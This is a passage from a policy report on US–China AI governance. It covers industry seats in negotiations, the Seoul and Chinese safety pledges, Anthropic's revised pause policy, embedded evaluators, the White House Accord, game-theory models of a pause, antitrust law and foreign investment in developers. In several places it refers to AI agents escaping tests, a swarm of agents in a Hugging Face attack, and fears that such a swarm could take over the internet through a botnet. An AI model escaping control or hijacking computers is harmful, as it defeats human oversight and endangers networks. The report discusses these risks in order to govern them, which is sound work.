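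The summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 brought officials and companies together, as a Track 1.5 meeting does, though it was more ceremonial. Chinese officials attended, as did Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China both endorsed a general declaration on AI risks. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading developers on a plan for governments to help test the developers' new models.

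Nobody can measure how much these meetings contributed to the official dialogue. They probably helped officials learn which subjects the other side would discuss, as Track 2 meetings on nuclear weapons have done. They can't show whether a company will accept a rule that costs it money, because nobody attending has the power to impose one.

### Seats on a technical committee

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gives company experts a continuing role. Its member governments set the limits on harmful chemicals, and technical committees advise them on how quickly industry can phase out each chemical. The committees include specialists from companies that make or use the chemicals.

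This worked especially well for halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Experts from industry, the armed forces and fire services examined where users really needed halons. They found that substitutes and recycled gas could meet most of the demand, and in 1992 governments agreed to end new production in developed countries by the start of 1994, six years earlier than planned. If a manufacturer claimed that aircraft would be unsafe without new halon, other fire engineers could easily contradict it, while officials alone would have struggled to.

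The committee for methyl bromide, a farm pesticide, had a harder time. Many of its experts had ties to producers or growers, and they disagreed for years about whether the alternatives were good enough. Company experts are most useful when some of them would profit from the substitute, or at least not lose from a ban.

An AI committee could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident. Engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek could compare what their logs record when an agent escapes from a test, then propose a standard form for the incident channel. US export rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners could require a licence for these discussions. The committee would not achieve much if it had to wait for a licence each time, so US officials would have to approve a list of subjects in advance.

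### Signing alongside governments

Companies have already signed political commitments with governments. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter promised to act against terrorist material online.

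The companies turned an existing industry group into an independent organisation and adopted a shared procedure for finding and removing videos of attacks. They used the procedure that October, after a gunman streamed an attack near a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Signing the Call therefore had practical results, although it was voluntary and China has not joined. It helped that no company wanted to host such videos and that removing them cost little.

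Burnham wants something similar for AI. He told the UN in September that Britain would try to persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and access to models, and would also try to get technology companies to sign on, according to the Associated Press' *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*. In November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and said he would seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four principles would be that humans can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good.

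A company that signed would find it harder to claim later that it had not understood the rule. But its signature could also weaken the government's promise. If OpenAI promised to report escapes and then failed to, US officials might tell China that OpenAI, not the United States, had broken its promise. To prevent this, the United States would have to promise separately to make its developers report. China would have to do the same for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

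The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, gives private interests even more power. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. The delegates have adopted more than 190 conventions this way, though a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI negotiation could hardly copy this system, because a developer chosen by the Chinese government would be very unlikely to vote against that government, while OpenAI might well vote against Kratsios.

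### How states kept Microsoft out of the UN's cyber talks

Companies can take part in talks between governments only if the governments agree. From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group open to all member states negotiated over security in cyberspace. Companies and campaign groups without official UN status could apply to attend its formal sessions, but any one government could block an application by objecting.

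In 2022 Russia blocked Microsoft and more than 20 other organisations, many of them Western. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded that February, objected to several Russian groups. The excluded organisations could still speak to the chair at informal meetings, and the governments agreed on a final report without them. But Microsoft runs networks that many governments depend on, and it had investigated Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine, so the rule let Russia exclude a company whose evidence it had more reason to fear than most governments did.

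Companies had better access to the separate negotiations for a UN convention against cybercrime. Microsoft took part and warned that the draft could expose honest security researchers to prosecution. Governments adopted the convention in December 2024 anyway. The company could raise objections but could not block the convention, which is probably the right balance.

The United States and China could easily repeat the mistake of the cyber talks. Chinese officials might reject Anthropic, which a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has attacked by name. US officials might reject Zhipu, a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Each government should choose which of its own companies take part, and neither should be able to reject the other's choices. The two governments would still control what the companies could see.

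### The case for including companies

Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", meaning that governments should build their own expertise before anyone wrote global rules. His remark is at least as good an argument for inviting people who already understand the technology.

Delangue's account of the July attack is a good example. US officials would have been reluctant to announce that a US company had needed a Chinese model to defend itself against US agents, and Chinese officials might not have known. This matters for any agreement on safeguards because a rule that makes models refuse all hacking requests could also stop victims from using them to investigate an attack. Somebody who had defended a network was more likely than a diplomat to notice this problem.

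Companies must carry out most of what governments agree to. AI developers could test a reporting form or an audit on their own systems before it became an obligation, as chemical companies did with inspections. If a procedure failed at both OpenAI and DeepSeek, the US and Chinese governments could fix it before either accused the other of a breach.

### The case against

No voter chose Altman or Amodei to speak for the public. Altman effectively conceded this when he told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

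The executives' requests also suit their businesses. Altman and Amodei, whose companies can afford large testing teams, wanted common testing standards. Delangue, whose platform hosts open models, wanted more open-source AI. This doesn't make any of them insincere, and the standards could be a good idea, but governments should ask who else would have to pay for them. If the required tests cost $50 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. The start-up would probably stop training frontier models, leaving the large developer with one fewer competitor.

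Countries without a frontier developer have a similar complaint. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the same Council meeting that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Talks between two governments and a few of their companies would leave out almost everyone the rules affect.

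Bengio raised a more fundamental objection in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." In his view, the race results from the companies' own choices. If executives sit beside the negotiators and repeat that competition leaves them no alternative, officials may spend their time on hotlines and never discuss whether some systems should be built at all.

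Amodei partly confirmed Bengio's point a few minutes later. He promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). So at least one company says it can slow down. But if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep racing. Governments are also racing. Trump told the UN that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there.

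Bengio is right that nothing in the technology forces companies to race, but he may be too hard on them in blaming them for most of the race. Either way, his advice that governments should not count on companies to slow down voluntarily holds. At the same meeting, Altman and Amodei were asking governments for common rules.

US executives could also damage the case for slowing down by making it themselves. Chinese state media have dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook" to preserve US dominance. A proposal from OpenAI to slow down would confirm this suspicion for many Chinese officials. They might take it more seriously from Bengio, who is Canadian and doesn't sell AI models.

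### Using companies' knowledge without giving them the decision

The Center for American Progress has proposed a working group of company experts and government officials. This is a sensible compromise, because governments would get technical answers while they negotiated and would still make the promises themselves. Its success would depend on who chose the experts and what the group could decide.

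Bengio's proposals would help with both. He told the Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies", a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He also wants governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance. Under licensing, a developer would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train, and the developer's own opinion would count only as evidence.

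A US–China working group could divide the work in the same way. Company engineers would explain what they can measure and how long it takes, scientists with no stake in a developer would check the engineers' answers, and officials would set the thresholds. Members should declare their shareholdings and employers, as the ozone committees now expect of their experts. The group should also include smaller developers, since they are the most likely to notice a rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

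Chinese engineers would be less free to disagree with their officials in front of Americans. They could still answer narrow questions, such as how many minutes it takes to shut down every copy of an agent. US officials would learn more about China's ability to keep a promise from those answers than from another general statement about human control.

Defining an incident is a good first task, because Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio all called for better incident reporting and no company would lose its main product by agreeing to it. On pacing, company experts can tell governments what a pause would involve and how a competitor might evade it. But their salaries and shares depend on whether there is a pause, so the two governments should hear their evidence and then make that decision without them.

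## Could developers restrain one another without a treaty?

Some developers don't want to wait for governments to decide on a pause. They could promise the public, or one another, to test their models, let outsiders check their work and slow down when a model looks dangerous. Companies can make such promises faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, and one promise can cover firms in several countries. But companies have found these promises easy to drop, and competition law may forbid the most important one, an agreement among rivals to slow down together.

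| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI | To publish safety frameworks and withhold any model whose risks they can't control | The companies, though outsiders can read the frameworks | No penalty |
| AI Safety Commitments, China, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | To test models, protect data and disclose more about safety | The companies | No penalty |
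| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Anthropic | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | To give outside evaluators the access an employee has | The evaluators | The evaluators report it |
| White House Accord, September 29, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | To set up internal controls and a board committee, and hire an outside auditor | The auditor | No legal penalty |

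### The Seoul pledge and its Chinese counterpart

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the original Seoul signatories. Each company was supposed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

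METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of them had signed after the summit, and Zhipu was not among the twelve. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not specified which capabilities would make them pause development, although that was the most demanding part of the promise. The grades measure what the companies wrote, not how they behaved, so a careful company could have scored badly.

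The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body close to China's industry ministry. The signatories promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. The overlap gives the two governments a starting point for talks, since a rule on red-teaming would require only what DeepSeek and OpenAI have already said they would do. However, the Chinese text has no clear equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model.

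California has since made some pledges enforceable. Under SB 53, the largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine a company that doesn't. However, a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic had made the firmest promise of any large developer. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not make its next models safe enough. On February 24, 2026, a new version took effect without that commitment, and no other company or government had a right to object. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

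Four months later Anthropic made a more limited offer, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Its reason for not stopping alone, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), was that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

The reversal suggests that a company's policy is an unreliable basis for a promise between states. A US negotiator who had cited Anthropic's pause pledge in January would have had to withdraw the point in March. The conditional offer may be more durable, because Anthropic could keep it without falling behind its competitors, but it requires nothing until they agree.

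### Evaluators inside the laboratory

On September 12, Dario Amodei published a plan for getting competitors to agree. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

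The first of his three steps is to place evaluators from an organisation such as METR inside each frontier developer. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

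Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The comparison makes his plan sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank. In his summary, embedded evaluators would check, report and advise, but could not stop a training run.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article, claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture would have a strong financial reason not to upset Anthropic. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an evaluator that Anthropic could decline to rehire. It would be better for a government or an industry-wide fund to pay.

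The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has not proposed embedded monitors and relies instead on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards and outside testing. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. If the United States offered China reports from embedded evaluators, China would have nothing similar to offer in return.

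Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how this could work. A model that showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer developed it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training or their use of AI to improve AI.

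The third step brings in China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. One stage is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the US–Soviet talks that capped missile numbers in the 1970s. The article objects that nobody has built an instrument to measure how fast an AI system is improving itself.

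Amodei's plan was badly received in Beijing, partly because he also urged tighter curbs on Chinese developers. A China Daily editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". On the same day, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned about AI improving itself. The Chinese government therefore seems to share some of Amodei's worry but disagree with him about who should be in charge.

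Some American critics agree with the editorial on that point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is currently leading the race it wants to slow. A limit that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader.

### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, but on September 29 he signed an accord with six companies. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it.

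The accord could still be useful to US negotiators. It covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and these auditors could produce records that a later agreement would need. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the terms requires any company to slow down. If a company dismissed its auditor, the president could embarrass it or use the coercive powers he already has.

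### "Police themselves"

The US government has also floated a proposal to ask US and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a September 5 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters cited one unnamed source for this. The White House declined to comment on the talks, and the Chinese ministries that Reuters contacted did not immediately respond.

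Beijing does not seem to have responded publicly to the idea since then. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the narrower plan for incident alerts on September 20, and Stanciuc reported the next day that China did not say at first whether it accepted that either.

China may dislike self-policing. In August the social media account Yuyuan Tantian demanded outside audits of US companies, and a promise by Anthropic to watch itself would offer much less. The companies would also have to trust each other. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the Anthropic model's answers. Anthropic would hesitate to send Moonshot details of a new attack method, and Moonshot might reasonably wonder how else the US government would use any data Moonshot sent back.

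Sharing technical warnings is still the most realistic form of self-policing, because a company loses little by helping a rival block an attack and would lose far more by slowing its own development.

### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. The illustrative numbers below show how each would rate the results, with higher numbers being better.

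| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories after the Hugging Face attack. Felstead gives the earlier example of a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

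**Penalties can change the answer.** Suppose the companies agree to pause and a company that continues anyway pays a penalty if someone catches it. Continuing is worth 1 more than pausing in either column, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1:

chance of being caught × size of penalty > 1

If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to be more than 4, which is as much as a company could gain by winning the race alone. If they catch four in five, anything above 1.25 is enough. Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of being caught. But without a penalty, even perfect detection won't deter a company that expects to face this choice only once.

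A rival can also penalize cheating by resuming its own work. Suppose the companies choose again every quarter, and B resumes permanently one quarter after A cheats. A gains 1 in the first quarter, then loses 2 in every later quarter, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If *w* is the chance that the race stays open from one quarter to the next, A's expected loss is 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which exceeds its gain whenever *w* is above one third. Retaliation therefore deters cheating unless a single quarter's head start is likely to settle the race. Amodei worries about self-improving AI partly because it could make a short lead decisive.

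**Observation may be enough if companies fear an accident more than they want to win.** The 4s in the table would then become 2s, because a developer that races ahead alone might lose control of its own model. A would prefer to pause if B pauses, and to continue only if B continues. It would need to see what B is doing, but nobody would have to threaten it. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably did fits these preferences. We can't tell from its competitors' statements whether they share them, since a company that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

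The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In its "Trust" case, both players would like to pause but fear that the other will exploit them. In its "Subversion" case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, Amodei's essay assumes the second case, with China as the laggard, and recommends export controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. This suggests that giving Chinese laboratories evidence about incidents could do more for a joint slowdown than the essay acknowledges, although a two-player model leaves out a great deal.

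David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks the idea is naive where China is concerned. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said China had already rejected slowing down. Sacks is right that no working system could verify a Chinese pause today. His objection applies less to an agreement among US companies, which could check each other through embedded evaluators. Even so, Chinese competition would limit how long they were willing to wait.

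### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

US companies that agreed to delay new models might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means that companies can't defend them by explaining why they made them. A pact to delay new models could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

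Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, since a company that loses an antitrust case pays triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

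The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Alaga and Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, and that other developers should then pause work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop.
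- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output.

Unfortunately, the terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

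Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to the Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint, filed in California on September 18, relies mainly on the favourable public replies to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and on a statement that employees of several laboratories had signed in July. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case looks weak so far, because US courts require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement, and a reply such as "Dario is right" is little evidence of one. A signed pacing agreement would give future plaintiffs a far better case.

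European law is at least as direct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Although the carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, an agreement among AI companies to hold back technology that might endanger it would also limit technical development.

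Unlike a US court applying the *per se* rule, the Commission can accept any kind of agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefit. A pact to withhold models that failed a common safety test might be accepted in a similar way, but a general slowdown would be harder to justify.

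China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bars competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with exceptions for agreements that serve certain public interests. In practice, DeepSeek and Moonshot would worry less about the statute than about whether officials approved of the agreement.

### Waivers and exemptions

US law has several ways of protecting cooperation between competitors, but none was written for a slowdown.

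The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits the companies' liability to actual rather than triple damages if they notify the government of the venture. Anthropic and OpenAI could use the Act to study safety together. But it generally does not cover an agreement that restricts the research a member does outside the venture, and pacing requires such a restriction. Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial.

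Companies can also ask the Justice Department to say, in a business review letter, whether it would sue over a planned arrangement. The letter would not prevent subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement if he finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials then supervise the meetings, and a company that follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the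 pandemic. Unlike the coercive parts of the Act, section 708 does not lapse if Congress fails to renew the Act.

An agreement between developers to share warnings about escaped agents would fit section 708 of the Defense Production Act fairly well. An agreement to slow down would be harder to justify, because the Act is meant to increase output. The president would also have to find that fast AI development threatened national defence, and Trump has said the reverse. Even then, the Act's antitrust defence would not apply in Europe.

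### What the authorities have said

In his essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said the government need not take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October 7 AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That request is much larger than Amodei's.

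US officials have mostly been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been investigating OpenAI, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

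The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He mentioned a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Both men may be right about sharing information on software flaws or failed safeguards, but the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one.

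A law that ordered every US developer to slow down under the same conditions would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that an international scheme replace any domestic one as soon as feasible. European guidelines from 2023 already favour agreements between companies that only carry out precise obligations in a binding treaty, at least where the aim is sustainability. A treaty that required pacing could therefore make it easier for companies to slow down together lawfully, which they hesitate to do by private agreement.

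## How do foreign investors, cloud partners and chip suppliers affect a government's position?

The AI developers that Washington and Beijing would have to restrain have more foreign ties than they appear to. Foreign funds own part of them, and some use data centres abroad. Some also rent computers from companies that own shares in them and compete with them. Any of these partners might help a government control a developer, or help the developer avoid that control.

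### Who owns the developers?

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The prospectus, published in October, shows that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That was about 55 percent of its revenue, and much of the spending presumably went to companies that own part of Anthropic.

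Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, though OpenAI has sold more shares since. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said in February 2026 that it expected its stake to reach about 13 percent. The table lists some of the main outside investors that the companies have announced.

| Developer | Foreign investors | Cloud and chip suppliers that have invested | Who controls the board |
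|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank; MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore); Qatar Investment Authority; MGX | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | A trust that can choose most of the directors |
| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority; MGX | Nvidia | Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX took over xAI in 2026 |

MGX, which has put money into all three, is an investment company founded by an Abu Dhabi state fund and the Emirati AI company G42.

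Chinese developers have similar ties. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, reported in 2024 that it owned about 36 percent of Moonshot AI. A venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company invested in Zhipu, and an Abu Dhabi state fund bought shares in the developer MiniMax when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Gulf governments have therefore invested in developers on both sides of the US–Chinese competition.

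### What can a minority shareholder control?

Minority shareholders can usually control very little by voting. After OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the OpenAI Foundation did, but the Foundation appoints the directors. Court filings that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes or board seat. A Gulf fund on similar terms could not order Anthropic to release a model or stop training one.

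Shareholders can have influence without votes. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers, but it had no seat on the board, which did not consult it before dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which could afford to hire everybody at OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to go, and Altman was back within five days.

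An investor also has influence over a company that will need more money. In a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Dario Amodei said he wanted Gulf money on purely financial terms, but worried that the hope of further investment could make an investor's requests harder to refuse. Anthropic is now in a stronger position, with $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. OpenAI reportedly expects that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in, so its investors could do more than Anthropic's to discourage a long pause.

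Some cloud partners own shares in an AI developer and also have its technology. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models until 2032, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their own cloud customers. If the United States promised China that it would withdraw a dangerous model, it would have to make sure these companies withdrew it too.

### How governments review foreign investment

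The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for national security risks. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. If the business has sensitive technology, CFIUS can also review a small stake that comes with a board seat, a say in decisions about the technology or access to technical information that isn't public. It usually can't review a passive stake of a few percent.

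Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a case itself. An investor generally has to file if it would need a US licence to receive the company's critical technology. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a July 2026 rule may exempt the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not G42, from some of these filings. A fund that a foreign government largely owns must also file before it buys 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business.

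A full CFIUS review can take 45 days, and an investigation can take another 45. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block or undo the deal. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that US officials had made Saudi Aramco's venture fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed.

More often, CFIUS lets a deal go ahead with conditions, which may include an outside monitor the government approves. Such a monitor is more independent than an auditor the developer chooses. But CFIUS can only address risks that come from the foreign investor, so it can't use a Qatari shareholding as a pretext to limit how fast Anthropic trains its models.

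China's 2021 rules put investment review under its state planning agency and its Commerce Ministry. Foreign investors must report any investment in the defence industry and any that gives them control of a company in important information technology. Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a review is needed, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a harder one, which they can extend. Investors can't appeal. In April 2026 the planning agency forbade Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, so Beijing evidently thinks that moving abroad doesn't take a company out of its jurisdiction.

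Since January 2025, the US Treasury has also barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models, so US and Chinese developers have few shareholders in common apart from funds in third countries.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

The US government has more influence through chips than through shares, because its export rules still apply to an advanced chip after a foreign buyer installs it.

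In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The list includes Emirati government agencies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic or Emirati state-owned companies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on it only until April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. The rule doesn't explain what that would involve.

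South-East Asia worries US officials more, because Chinese companies rent computing power there. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close this route. A supplier in any country now needs a US licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies headquartered in Macau and in other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

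That limit is low, since 750 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. But a higher limit would have been easier to evade, because a Chinese company could have rented a few thousand chips in each of several unconnected data centres.

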